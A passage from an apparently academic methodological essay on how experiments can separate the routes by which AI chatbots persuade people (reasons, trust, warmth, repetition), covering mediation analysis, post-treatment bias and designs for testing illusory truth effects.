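Each single strategy scored highest on the questions about its own mechanism. A general tendency to answer some questions higher is an unlikely explanation, because the same set would then have scored highest for every strategy. Signing is also unlikely to have produced this pattern. People answered these questions after deciding whether to sign, and signing may well have made them report more commitment. But the strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16 to 24 percentage points, and signing would not make one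 group report regret and another report planning.

The answers could still reflect whether people recognized the AI's tactics. Someone whose chatbot kept asking about regret can truthfully report that regret came up, whether or not it influenced them.

The pattern also doesn't show that each strategy left the other mechanisms unchanged. The formal check compared each strategy's score on its own questions with the average for the other seven strategies and left out the control group. An emotional appeal could pass that comparison while also raising commitment and regret well above their level in a neutral conversation. Those scores matter as much as the emotion score for separating the routes. The combined strategy was the most effective at getting signatures, but it can't separate the routes because it raised nearly every score.

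People's reports of how much they learned also need careful interpretation. In the first experiment, the versions of the conversation from which people said they learned more also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87 across 15 versions, but reported learning showed no such link with signing. The new information may have changed people's attitudes, or people whose attitudes had changed may have concluded that they must have learned something.

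### When to ask, and whom to keep

If a researcher asks residents how convincing the chatbot's reasons were before asking what they think of the driving charge, the first question may prompt them to think about those reasons again. Residents who had barely noticed the reasons would then weigh them, which would increase the measured effect of argument strength. Asking about the charge first avoids this, but residents' new attitudes may then influence how they rate the reasons.

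Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, analyse a closely related problem with measuring moderators, which are characteristics that may make a treatment work better for some people than for others. Asking about a moderator before the treatment can change how people respond to the treatment, but if the question comes afterwards, the treatment can change their answers. Without further assumptions, neither order shows even whether the moderator strengthens or weakens the effect. The same is true of a third design, which randomises the order, as a survey in Kenya did with questions about the security of people's land rights.

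Randomizing the question order would still be useful for manipulation checks, because the researcher could see whether asking about the reasons first changes support for the charge. This effect may often be small. Blackwell and colleagues cite recent studies in which the placement of manipulation checks made little difference, although they warn against assuming that this holds everywhere. When only one order is possible, the attitude question should come first, since attitude is the outcome the experiment is designed to measure.

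A more damaging error is to drop people who fail the check. The treatment may affect which residents remember what the chatbot argued, and if it does, excluding those who can't remember leaves groups that are no longer comparable. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, examined 75 experimental studies from three leading political-science journals. In 35 of them, researchers selected people by, or adjusted for, something the treatment could have affected.

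They demonstrated the harm with their own experiment. About 1,200 Americans read a short biography of a state judge, and half of them read a version that also said Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The mention of Trump reduced support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. Yet among people who placed themselves close to the judge politically, it appeared to increase support by 0.26. That comparison was between different kinds of people. The mention of Trump had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it.

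Exclusion can even create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose half of all people think it right to push the stranger off the bridge in the trolley problem, and advice changes nobody's mind. Suppose also that everyone who agrees with the advice remembers it, but only half of those who disagree do. If the researcher keeps only those who remember, 67 per cent of the remaining people who were advised to push will approve of pushing, compared with 33 per cent of those advised against it.

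This risk affects *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an earlier experiment by the researchers who tested advice with and without reasons. They recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. Many of the others may have forgotten only who the adviser was, which need not bias the result. Analysing all 1,851 would show how much the exclusion matters. The later experiment used the same rule, but its comparison between advice with and without reasons is safer if the exclusion distorts both conditions equally.

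### Treatments that imply other facts

Even when no participants are excluded from the analysis, a treatment can change beliefs that the researcher did not mean to change. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about using force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. In the simplest version, this detail shifted beliefs about all ten background features they asked about, including the country's wealth, religion and oil reserves. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that people would be less likely to see these features as results of democracy.

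Information equivalence requires that the versions of a treatment leave people with the same beliefs about everything except the feature under study. Source labels easily violate this requirement. If residents learn that transport engineers built the chatbot, they may infer that it has better traffic data, so the label gives them a reason to accept its claims as well as a cue. Manipulating warmth can also violate it, because people often perceive a warm chatbot as more personalised.

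Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies. Telling people to think about the situation in general terms did not help. Specifying background details reduced the differences on those details and closely related ones, but not on others, such as religion and oil reserves. The best remedy was a story in which chance determined whether a fragile democracy survived. A gunman shot the president, who either lived, and the country stayed democratic, or died, and the army took over.

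An experiment on the driving charge could tell all residents that the arguments were written in advance and that a draw would decide whether an engineer's chatbot or a shop's chatbot delivered them. Residents would then have less reason to think that the engineer's version contained better evidence. But much of an expert's influence in ordinary life may come from the belief that experts choose better evidence, so the experiment would measure a narrower effect. People can also still draw different inferences when they know that chance decided. In another experiment in the same article, some people read that they had won a childcare place in a lottery at work and others that they had lost, and the two groups formed different beliefs about the employer, perhaps because the winners assumed that more places were available.

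### What people can't report about themselves

Asking people whether the AI influenced them may not be a reliable check. In Krügel and colleagues' earlier experiment, 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67 per cent thought this was true of the other participants.

The 80 per cent figure doesn't prove that people were mistaken, because advice can shift the average considerably without changing most people's judgments. The stronger evidence comes from the judgments people said they would have made without advice. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, these judgments should have been about the same whichever advice people received. Instead, people advised to sacrifice one person for five were more likely to say they would have approved of the sacrifice anyway. They seem to have adopted the advice and mistaken it for their own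 opinion.

Excluding people who misremembered the adviser or the advice also weakens this evidence. If people who agreed with the advice remembered it better, the remaining groups would have differed in their original opinions, even if everyone knew exactly what they would have thought without the advice. Recording opinions before the advice would avoid this problem, because researchers could compare those opinions with what people later say they would have thought.

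### A checklist

1. Before writing any prompts, name the feature that each version should change and the rival variables that should stay level, and set the largest acceptable difference for each rival.
2. Run trial conversations, count the words and claims, and have blind raters from both sides of the issue judge the arguments.
3. Ask a separate group of people what else they infer from each version, including facts about the source that nobody stated.
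4. Record prior opinions and test attention before assigning anyone to a group.
5. After the conversation, ask for the attitude first and the checks second, or randomise the order if the sample is large enough.
6. Repeat the text checks on the real conversations, because a chatbot may respond to real participants differently than it did in the trials.
7. Analyse everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, including those who failed a check.
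8. If a rival variable moved, report the result as the effect of the whole version, and run another group in which only the rival changes.

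## Estimating how much of the change passes through each route

Suppose the manipulation checks succeed, and the chatbot's case for the driving charge raises support by 10 points compared with a neutral chat. To estimate how many of those points came from the reasons, researchers usually measure an expected effect of the reasons, such as how many each resident can recall afterwards, and treat it as a mediator. The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that passes through the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest. Despite its name, the direct effect includes the influence of trust, warmth and repetition, as well as of any reasons that residents weighed and then forgot.

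Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, define both effects by imagining the same person under different conditions. Let t be 1 if a resident talks with the chatbot about the charge and 0 if the resident has the neutral chat. M(1) and M(0) are the numbers of reasons the resident would recall in each case. Y(t, m) is the support the resident would express in condition t while recalling m reasons, and E is the average over all residents.

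- Total effect: E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- Indirect effect: E[Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))]
- Direct effect: E[Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t))]

The indirect effect compares two levels of recall in the same condition, and the direct effect compares two conditions at the same level of recall.

Suppose one resident would recall one reason and put her support at 40 after the neutral chat, but would recall three reasons and put it at 50 after the conversation about the charge. If she had that conversation but recalled only the one reason she would have recalled after the neutral chat, she would put her support at 46. Her indirect effect at t = 1 is 50 − 46 = 4 points, and her direct effect at t = 0 is 46 − 40 = 6 points, which add up to the total effect of 10. In general, the total effect equals the indirect effect at t = 1 plus the direct effect at t = 0, and it also equals the indirect effect at t = 0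 plus the direct effect at t = 1. If recall affects support equally in both conditions, the two indirect effects are the same, and so are the two direct effects.

Researchers can observe either the 40 or the 50, depending on which chat she has, but never the 46, because nobody can have the conversation and also have the memory they would have had without it. Every estimate of an indirect effect therefore relies on an assumption about that missing number.

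### How 40 per cent can become 10

The standard method, which Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised in 1986, uses two regressions. The first estimates a, the number of extra reasons that residents recall because of the conversation. The second estimates b, the extra support associated with each additional reason recalled, among residents in the same condition. If both relationships are linear, the indirect effect is a × b.

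If the conversation adds 2 remembered reasons and each is associated with 2 more points of support, the indirect effect is 4 points, and 40 per cent of the 10-point change appears to be argument-driven. That label needs some care even if the arithmetic is right, because a count of reasons doesn't measure their strength.

The larger problem is estimating b. The researcher randomly assigned residents to have the conversation, so the estimate of a is sound. But the number of reasons residents remembered was not randomly assigned, and depended on their memory, their interest in the subject and their character.

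Suppose half the residents are open-minded. After the conversation, each of them recalls 4 reasons and each of the others recalls 2, and the open-minded residents' support for the charge is 4 points higher. After the neutral chat, everyone recalls 2 fewer reasons, and the gap in support is the same. Dividing 4 points by 2 reasons gives the slope of 2. But suppose 3 of the 4 points come from open-mindedness itself, because open-minded people are readier to accept a new policy however much they remember about it. The 2 extra reasons then add only 1 point together, so the true slope is 0.5, the indirect effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1 point, and the share falls from 40 to 10 per cent. The total effect is still 10 points. Recruiting more residents would make the estimate of 40 per cent more precise but would not correct it.

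In real data, recall would also vary among equally open-minded people. A researcher who had measured open-mindedness before the conversation could compare those people with one another and get closer to the true slope. But prior sympathy for the charge could distort the estimate in the same way, and so could other unmeasured traits.

Sequential ignorability is the assumption that rules all this out. It requires, first, that treatment is assigned at random. It also requires that, among people in the same condition with the same recorded background, the value of the mediator is as good as random, so nothing else that affects how many reasons they recall also affects their support. Randomising the conversation secures only the first requirement. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) point out in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* that this kind of analysis embeds an observational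 study of the mediator inside the experiment.

Without the second part, researchers can learn very little from the data about the indirect effect. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay, in which Americans read a news story about immigration. Of those who saw a negative story with a picture of a Latino man, 60 per cent were anxious and 82 per cent opposed immigration, compared with 33 and 64 per cent of the others. These figures alone don't show that anxiety carried much of the 18-point difference in opposition. Imai and colleagues simulated a population that could have produced these results and found that, based on the experiment alone, the indirect effect among people who saw the negative story could be anywhere from −18 to 83 percentage points. When the mediator and outcome each have only two values, the possible range from such an experiment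 always includes zero.

Researchers who have only this kind of data can run a sensitivity analysis to work out how badly the assumption would have to fail before their conclusion changed. In the example of the driving charge, each point of the 4-point gap that comes from open-mindedness itself lowers the share by 10 percentage points, so the share falls to zero if all 4 points do. Researchers can then compare those figures with how much of the gap the measured traits explain. If education, age and party together explain half a point, an unmeasured trait that explained 3 points would have to be unusually powerful, though the analysis can't rule one out.

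### When trust and learning affect each other

Open-mindedness exists before the conversation starts, but trust in the chatbot may grow during it. If residents who come to trust the chatbot also take in more of its reasons, trust affects both learning and support. Imai and colleagues point out that standard mediation analysis can't handle such a variable, even when researchers have measured it, because the treatment affects the variable and the variable affects the mediator.

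Suppose that of the 10 points, 3 pass through learning alone, 2 through trust alone, 2 through both because trust made residents learn more, and 3 through neither. The indirect effect is then 5 points through learning and 4 through trust. These add up to 9, although only 7 points pass through either route, because the 2 points that pass through both are counted twice. A researcher who assigned those 2 points to one route would have to justify the choice.

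This also assumes that trust comes first. In the experiment on final examinations by Petty and colleagues, strong arguments raised the speaker's perceived expertise, so learning can also produce trust. In a long conversation, each probably leads to the other in turn, and questions asked only at the end can't show which came first. Asking about trust halfway through would give some idea of the order, but it might make residents think about trust.

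### Changing the mediator as well as the conversation

One remedy is to manipulate the mediator in an experiment too. Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005), in *Establishing a Causal Chain*, argue that when a psychological process is easy to manipulate and to measure, a series of experiments is better than a statistical mediation analysis. One experiment would test whether the conversation makes residents remember more reasons, and another whether remembering more reasons makes them more favourable to the charge.

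Both links can hold on average even if the conversation changes no one's attitude by giving them reasons. Suppose half the residents are policy enthusiasts. They remember 4 more reasons after the conversation, but their minds are made up, so no reason moves them. The other half have little interest in transport. They remember none of what the chatbot said, though each reason would have moved them by 4 points if they had remembered it. On average the conversation adds 2 reasons and a reason is worth 2 points, so the estimate from the two experiments would again be an indirect effect of 4 points. The true indirect effect is zero, because the people who remember the reasons are not the people who respond to them. Imai and colleagues note that the true average can even be negative when both links are positive.

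Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) raise this difficulty, among others, in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* They welcome experiments on mediators but argue that experiments don't remove every problem. A manipulation meant for one mediator can easily change others. For example, a task that helps residents remember the reasons might also make the charge seem important. A manipulation may also change the mediator in only some people, in which case the result applies only to them. They conclude that learning about mediators is much harder than psychologists had supposed.

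Imai and colleagues propose designs that meet some of these objections, but each requires further assumptions. In the parallel design, the researcher randomly splits the sample between two experiments. In the first, the researcher randomises only the conversation. In the second, the researcher randomises the conversation and also sets the mediator, for example by having residents from both conditions read a list of the chatbot's reasons, of randomly chosen length, just before they give their opinion. If the conversation raises support by 10 points in the first experiment and by 6 points among people who have read the same list in the second, the direct effect is 6 points and the indirect effect is 4.

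That subtraction depends on two assumptions. First, reading a reason on a list must have the same effect as remembering it from the conversation. This would fail if residents took the list as a sign that the researchers favoured the charge. Second, a reason must affect each resident's attitude as much after the conversation as after the neutral chat. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which this second assumption holds on average but for no individual. The formula then gives an indirect effect of zero, although the true effect is as large as it could be.

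Some researchers have set a mediator directly. Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to alter activity in a region at the front of the brain while people decided whether to accept offers of money. Everyone wore the same apparatus and nobody knew whether it was affecting them, so the procedure itself was unlikely to influence their choices. But the pulses had a larger effect when the offer was unfair than when it was fair, which violates the condition that the mediator has the same effect in both treatments.

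In a crossover design, each person goes through both conditions. The researcher records the mediator in the first period, then gives the person the other condition while holding the mediator at that value. This would reveal the missing 46 for the resident who began with the neutral chat. The design works only if the first period has no lasting effect, and persuasion usually has one. A resident who starts with the conversation will already have heard the case for the charge when she begins the neutral chat.

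Imai and colleagues avoid this problem in an example about hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent employers invented résumés under names that sounded either white or African American. Imai and colleagues suggest instead sending the real résumés of Black applicants unaltered to some employers and under white-sounding names to other, randomly matched employers. This would change the perceived race while keeping each applicant's actual qualifications, and no employer would see the same résumé twice.

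The same method would suit chatbots, because researchers can control the reasons in a text far better than the reasons in a memory. To estimate how much of a warm chatbot's extra influence comes from giving different reasons than a neutral-sounding one, they could record the reasons the neutral-sounding chatbot gave one resident and have the warm chatbot give exactly those reasons to a similar resident. Comparing residents who received these borrowed reasons with residents who talked freely with the warm chatbot would show how much its own choice of reasons added. The warm chatbot would have to word the borrowed reasons naturally, or they would lose some of their force.

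When researchers can't set a mediator, they may still be able to push it in one direction, which Imai and colleagues call an encouragement design. In the immigration experiment, researchers could ask a random group to write about something that had once made them anxious. For the driving charge, they could ask a random half of residents to take notes so that they remember more. The push must affect attitudes only through the mediator, and it must not shift anyone's mediator in the opposite direction. Writing about a fear sometimes relieves it, which would violate the second condition. Bullock and colleagues also warned that the most informative results apply only to people who respond to the push.

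These designs narrow the estimates modestly. In the simulated immigration population, the possible indirect effect among people who saw the negative story ranged from −18 to 83 points without them. The parallel design narrowed that range to between 9 and 69, and the encouragement design narrowed it to between 3 and 72. Both ranges exclude zero, which shows that anxiety increased opposition in that condition, but they are far too wide to establish what share of the story's effect passed through anxiety.

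### Blocking a route

Acharya and colleagues start from the parallel design but drop the assumption that the mediator works equally in both conditions, so their answer is less specific. Their main example is a survey about nominees to the US Supreme Court. Some people learn only whether a nominee is Black or white, and may guess the nominee's party from that. Others also learn the party. If race matters less when people know the party, guesses about party must have been part of the reason race mattered.

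The controlled direct effect is the effect that remains when the mediator is fixed. Subtracting it from the total effect gives the eliminated effect, the amount that disappears when the route is blocked. In the version of the driving-charge experiment where everyone reads the same list of reasons, the total effect is 10 points, the controlled direct effect is 6 and the eliminated effect is 4.

Acharya and colleagues show that the eliminated effect combines two things that their design can't separate. One is the indirect effect, which here is the support residents gained because the conversation gave them reasons. The other is an interaction, meaning the conversation has a different effect once people have the reasons. For example, a friendly chatbot may sway people less when they are well informed, whether or not the chatbot informed them. The size of the eliminated effect also depends on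 where the researcher fixes the mediator, so a list of weak reasons might eliminate 1 point and a list of strong ones 4.

Their two applications gave very different results. Telling people the nominee's party removed most of the effect of race. In a survey about attacking a country with a nuclear programme, Americans were less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy. Telling them how much of a threat the country posed widened this gap, though one might expect it to shrink. Threat plainly played some part in these judgments, but nobody could express that part as a percentage of the effect.

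In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, banning the AI from using evidence and reasoning came close to blocking a route, and belief fell about 7 points less as a result. Those 7 points are the share due to evidence only if the AI's other appeals worked equally well with and without it. An appeal to sympathy for victims may well work better after facts have weakened a belief, in which case part of the 7 points comes from the combination of the two.

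### Why there may be no single share

The trouble with interactions remains even if a researcher measures and controls every ingredient perfectly. Suppose a chatbot argues for the driving charge in four ways, and the figures below are exact.

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | +2 | +3 |
| Reasons | +8 | +12 |

Adding reasons to the neutral chatbot raises its effect from 2 to 8 points, a gain of 6. Adding them to the warm chatbot raises it from 3 to 12, a gain of 9. So reasons account for half of the 12 points if they are added before warmth, and three-quarters if they are added after it. Warmth accounts for 4 points if it is added second and 1 if it is added first.

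Of the 12 points, 2 come from bare assertion, 6 from reasons alone and 1 from warmth alone. The last 3 appear only when reasons and warmth occur together. The researcher could split those 3 points equally and credit reasons with 7.5, but this would be a convention. Chaiken's theory predicts such combined effects.

The two versions of the indirect effect differ for the same reason. In the simulated immigration population, the change in anxiety raised opposition by 30 percentage points among people who saw the negative story, but the same change would have lowered it by 4.5 points among people who did not, so a single estimate of the share that passes through anxiety cannot describe both effects.

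Which number to use often depends on the exact question. A warm chatbot's effect would fall by 9 points if it stopped giving reasons, while a neutral-sounding chatbot's effect would rise by 6 if it started giving them. A report that gives all four cells lets readers answer either question, but one that gives only "75 per cent argument-driven" doesn't show which comparison produced the figure.

### Reasoning as the "sole significant mediator"

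In an earlier version of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues called reasoning-based tactics the "sole significant mediator" of belief change. In the current abstract, they say only that larger falls in belief were linked to factual argument rather than to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

The analysis covered 659 people from the Baseline, Just-the-Facts, Concise and No Facts versions of the conversation. GPT-4o rated the AI's first message for its use of 16 strategies, such as offering alternative explanations or telling stories. Costello and colleagues condensed these ratings into five components: facts and evidence, sources and experts, rapport, stories, and harms and empathy. They then estimated how the prompts changed each component and how each component related to the fall in belief.

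Using the AI's first message has a clear advantage over asking people how much they learned. The AI wrote it before the conversation had changed anyone's mind, so persuasion can't have raised the rating. But the message still depended on what the participant had said. Someone who makes a specific, checkable claim is easier to rebut with facts and may also be more likely to respond to them, which is the same problem that open-mindedness poses.

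The prompts also changed several components at once. Compared with the baseline, the ban on facts lowered the score for facts and evidence by 1.9 standard deviations and raised the score for stories by 1.8. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of losing facts from the effect of gaining stories. Four prompts provide only three independent comparisons, too few to determine separate slopes for five components. The rest of the evidence has to come from differences between people who had the same prompt, where nothing was randomised.

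The other four components may also have had effects, because a "sole significant" mediator means only that the data did not clearly show an effect for the others. The evidence against a large contribution from rapport is stronger, because belief fell at least as far in the versions where the AI built much less rapport.

Participants' own explanations add little. Most of those who said they had been persuaded mentioned the AI's evidence and logic. However, the question asked people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive about the AI's comments, and people rarely answer such a question by saying that they simply liked the AI. The randomised ban remains the best support for the claim that evidence and reasoning mattered. The mediation model makes facts a more likely explanation for the ban's effect than the other components, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how much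 of the effect is due to facts.

### Learning and trust in Walter's experiments

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) makes the broader claim that learning and trust drive persuasion and enjoyment does not, but the evidence for this is thinner. Walter ran two experiments in which GPT-4o tried to move Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale. The analysis of what drives persuasion comes from the second experiment, on immigration, in which 838 people talked with the AI or a paid human persuader, or read a text with the same arguments. Afterwards they rated from 0 to 100 how much they had learned, how far they had reinterpreted what they already knew, how much they trusted the source and how much they enjoyed the experience.

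People who reported more learning, reinterpretation or trust had moved further towards the middle. Enjoyment made no clear difference once the analysis took the other ratings into account. Walter writes in the abstract that the analysis "reveals" what drives persuasion, but states in the text that these results are correlational. Because people gave the ratings after the persuasion, changing their minds may have raised the ratings rather than the other way round.

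The relationship with learning is also small and unstable. Ten more points of reported learning went with a move of 0.024 points on the seven-point scale, so going from no reported learning to the maximum corresponds to about a quarter of a point. In another regression in the same paper, which adjusts for how far from the middle people started, those who reported more learning ended up further from the middle. The two methods may disagree because people who start at the extremes have more room to move inwards, but if learning were driving the change, the direction of the relationship shouldn't depend on the method.

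Estimating an indirect effect also requires knowing how the treatment affects the mediator. The second experiment had no group that went without persuasion, so it can't show how much trust or learning the persuasion produced. The first experiment, on US support for Ukraine, had a comparison chatbot, and participants trusted the persuasive chatbot less than that one. The persuasive chatbot still changed people's attitudes, but if trust makes people more persuadable, its indirect effect through trust would be negative. This was a demanding comparison, though, because the other chatbot was instructed to make people feel validated in their opinions.

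Trust may instead change how much the reasons shift people's opinions, which would make it part of an interaction. Walter found that learning was more strongly related to opinion change among people who trusted the source. Costello and colleagues have firmer evidence of this kind because they measured trust in AI before the conversation. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a 2.1-point larger effect. People one standard deviation below average in trust still changed by 10.7 points.

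The random assignment to the three formats provides the best evidence about enjoyment. People enjoyed talking with the AI more than reading the text, but it didn't change their attitudes any more than the text did. Enjoyment alone therefore can't have had a large effect, unless the text was duller but equally persuasive because it presented every argument in full.

Walter also found that in conversations with the AI, each additional argument was associated with about 0.1 points less movement towards the middle, and took this as a sign that the AI argued too much. But a chatbot often responds to resistance with another argument, so the most stubborn people would hear the most arguments even if every argument helped. When Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompts in the British experiments, prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive.

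## Testing for the effect of repetition

Repetition is easier to isolate than trust or learning because a researcher can repeat a statement without giving people any new reason to accept it. One classic procedure for this measures liking, and the other measures belief.

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, studied how repetition affects liking. In one experiment, 72 people thought they were learning to pronounce foreign words. They saw nonsense words for about two seconds at a time, some once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. The experimenter then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess each one's meaning on a scale from 0 (bad) to 6 (good). Words they had never seen averaged 2.56, and words they had seen 25 times averaged 3.61. Because the frequent words differed from person to person, a pleasant sound could not explain the result.

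People might have rated the frequent words higher only because practice made them easier to say, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at. The characters' average rating still rose with repetition, from 2.67 to 3.78. When he used yearbook photographs and asked people how much they might like each man, the average rose from 2.79 to 3.61.

The procedure for testing how repetition affects belief comes from *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977). Students rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. The statements were plausible but obscure, such as the false claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial. Some statements appeared in every session and the rest did not. Over the sessions, students rated the repeated statements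 as more likely to be true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the others stayed level.

### How much repetition adds

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimate that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 20, that would be about 7 points. The effect varied widely between studies and was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia and similar statements (0.41).

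Nearly all of this evidence compares repeated and new statements rated by the same person. Only 5 of the 366 effect sizes compare a group that judged repeated statements with a group that judged new ones, and their average is 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61. So researchers know much less about what happens when everything a person hears on a subject is familiar, as may be true for someone who always asks the same chatbot.

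Most experiments repeat a statement only a few times. Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. In their second experiment, 57 people saw trivia statements and, a week later, rated how true they were on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Earlier showings | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

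The first showing added 0.62 points, the next eight added a total of 0.52, and the last eighteen added 0.09. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Because later showings add so little, the effect of repetition is hard to detect by comparing heavy and light users of a chatbot. If the light users have already heard a claim ten times, the heavy users will believe it only slightly more, even though repetition has affected both groups.

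Liking also rises quickly at first, but it can fall again. A meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found an inverted U. Hassan and Barber put its peak at about 62 exposures, or about ten for advertisements.

People's exposure before the experiment also matters. When other researchers found no exposure effect for ordinary English words, Zajonc replied that they should not have expected one. If liking grows with the logarithm of exposure, going from 1 encounter to 10 adds 1 unit (in base 10), but going from 1,000 to 1,010 adds only 0.004. Ten more mentions by a chatbot should therefore not noticeably increase liking for the driving charge among residents who have argued about it for years. The same repetition could increase their liking for an obscure claim about the charge much more.

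Repetition can also make readers suspect an attempt to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system stated one, three, five or seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. The analysis suggested that repetition made the claim more believable but also raised this suspicion, which lowered belief. The estimates of these two effects come from a statistical model of measured mediators, so they are less secure than the estimate of repetition's total effect. Still, the experiment shows how two opposing effects could add up to a total near zero.

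### Ease, knowledge and warnings

The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process information, which *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains clearly. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people notice the ease more readily than its cause. Ease is often a fair sign that a claim makes sense, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. People go wrong when they treat ease that comes from repetition as the same sign. Clear print, which also has nothing to do with a claim's merit, has a similar effect.

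Another explanation, the referential theory, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so the statement seems more coherent. Under both explanations, the effect should persist when the statement is reworded, which matters because a chatbot seldom repeats itself word for word. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the effect was at least as large for reworded statements as for identical ones (0.63 against 0.36), although the difference was not reliable and only 16 effect sizes involved rewording.

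Knowledge does not fully protect people from the effect of repetition. Repetition raised belief in climate-sceptical claims even among people who endorse climate science, and Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which people who knew that the leopard is not the fastest land animal still found the claim that it is more believable after repetition. The evidence on absurd claims is mixed. Hassan and Barber report an effect even for the claim that the earth is a perfect square, but Ye and colleagues conclude that repetition does not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements.

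In the meta-analysis, general warnings that some statements may be false made no reliable difference to the effect of repetition, whether people got them before first seeing the statements or before judging them. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a general warning, so it probably wouldn't remove the effect. Specific information worked better, and people who learned that particular statements were false or came from an unreliable source rated them slightly less true than new ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. A label alone was not enough, though that finding rests on only five effect sizes.

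The effect was also smaller when people judged a statement's truth as they first encountered it (0.10) than when they did an unrelated task (0.42). Ye and colleagues note that this reduction appears to fade after about two days. Asking residents during the conversation whether they believe each claim may therefore remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

### Telling belief from liking

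A higher truth rating could mean only that people give familiar things higher marks on any scale. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*. They had 1,000 people in the UK rate statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was). Participants later rated some of those statements again, along with new ones, on either the same scale or a different one.

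When people had already seen a statement while rating it for a quality other than truth, they rated its truth 0.26 points higher on a six-point scale (interval 0.12 to 0.39). Repetition did not raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment, so the effect was specific to truth. It also did not raise truth ratings when people had already rated the statement for truth, which agrees with the meta-analysis.

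This does not rule out the mere exposure effect, because none of the four scales measured liking. A statement about children dying in house fires is sad whether or not people like it. For the driving charge, a researcher would need to ask whether a repeated claim is true, how important its subject is and how much people like the charge. A separate group should answer each question. *True and Moral by Repetition*, a study of positive stereotypes, uses separate groups so that judgments of truth and moral judgments can't affect each other.

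If only the truth ratings rise, the result is an illusory truth effect, and if only liking rises, it is a mere exposure effect. If all the ratings rise, people may just be giving familiar things higher ratings. A rise in both truth and liking is harder to interpret, because someone who has come to believe that the charge cuts traffic has a reason to like it. The chatbot could therefore also repeat claims that have no bearing on the charge's merits, such as the number of roads that enter the zone. If residents like the charge more after hearing those claims, belief in its benefits can't explain why.

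### Crossing repetition with reasons

A chatbot that repeats a claim often repeats the reasons for it too, so ordinary conversations can't show whether the repetition or the reasons changed someone's belief. An experiment can separate their effects by varying them independently.

The researcher would write a few dozen plausible but obscure claims about city traffic and randomly split them into two halves for each resident. In each of four short chats over two weeks, the chatbot would mention the same half without giving reasons. In a fifth chat, it would state all the claims, adding a reason to a random half of them, and the resident would rate the truth of each claim right after reading it. Each reason would appear only once, whether its claim was new or familiar. The table shows invented results on a scale from 0 to 100.

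| What changes belief | New claim, no reason | Repeated claim, no reason | New claim, reason | Repeated claim, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition alone | 50 | 57 | 50 | 57 |
| Reasons alone | 50 | 50 | 62 | 62 |
| Each adds its own effect | 50 | 57 | 62 | 69 |
| Repetition matters only without reasons | 50 | 57 | 62 | 62 |
| Repetition strengthens reasons | 50 | 50 | 62 | 69 |

In the third row, 7 points are exposure-driven whether or not residents are given a reason. In the fourth, residents rely on familiarity only when they have no reason to go on, so a chatbot that explained itself would gain nothing by repetition. In the last row, familiarity has an effect only when a reason is given, perhaps because people find it easier to follow an argument about something they have met before. Those extra 7 points come from the combination and can't be credited to repetition or the reason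 alone. A rating below 50 for repeated claims without reasons would suggest that residents felt pressured, as the readers of the microcredit interview seem to have.

Some of the reasons should be weak, to test whether the 12 points they add are argument-driven. Measuring support for the charge itself requires separate groups, because the case for it can't be both new and repeated for the same person. One group would hear the case once and the other five times, and the first group's remaining chats would cover other material.

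None of the human experiments described here varied how often a chatbot repeated a claim. Ye and colleagues list trivia, headlines, conspiracy theories, political claims and advertisements among the materials of their 182 studies, but not conversations with AI. The British experiments that counted a chatbot's claims measured how many it made, not how often it repeated the same one. The illusory truth effect probably extends to chatbots, since so many kinds of material produce it, but we don't know how large it would be or whether it would persist in a conversation where people can object.

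### Opinions and values

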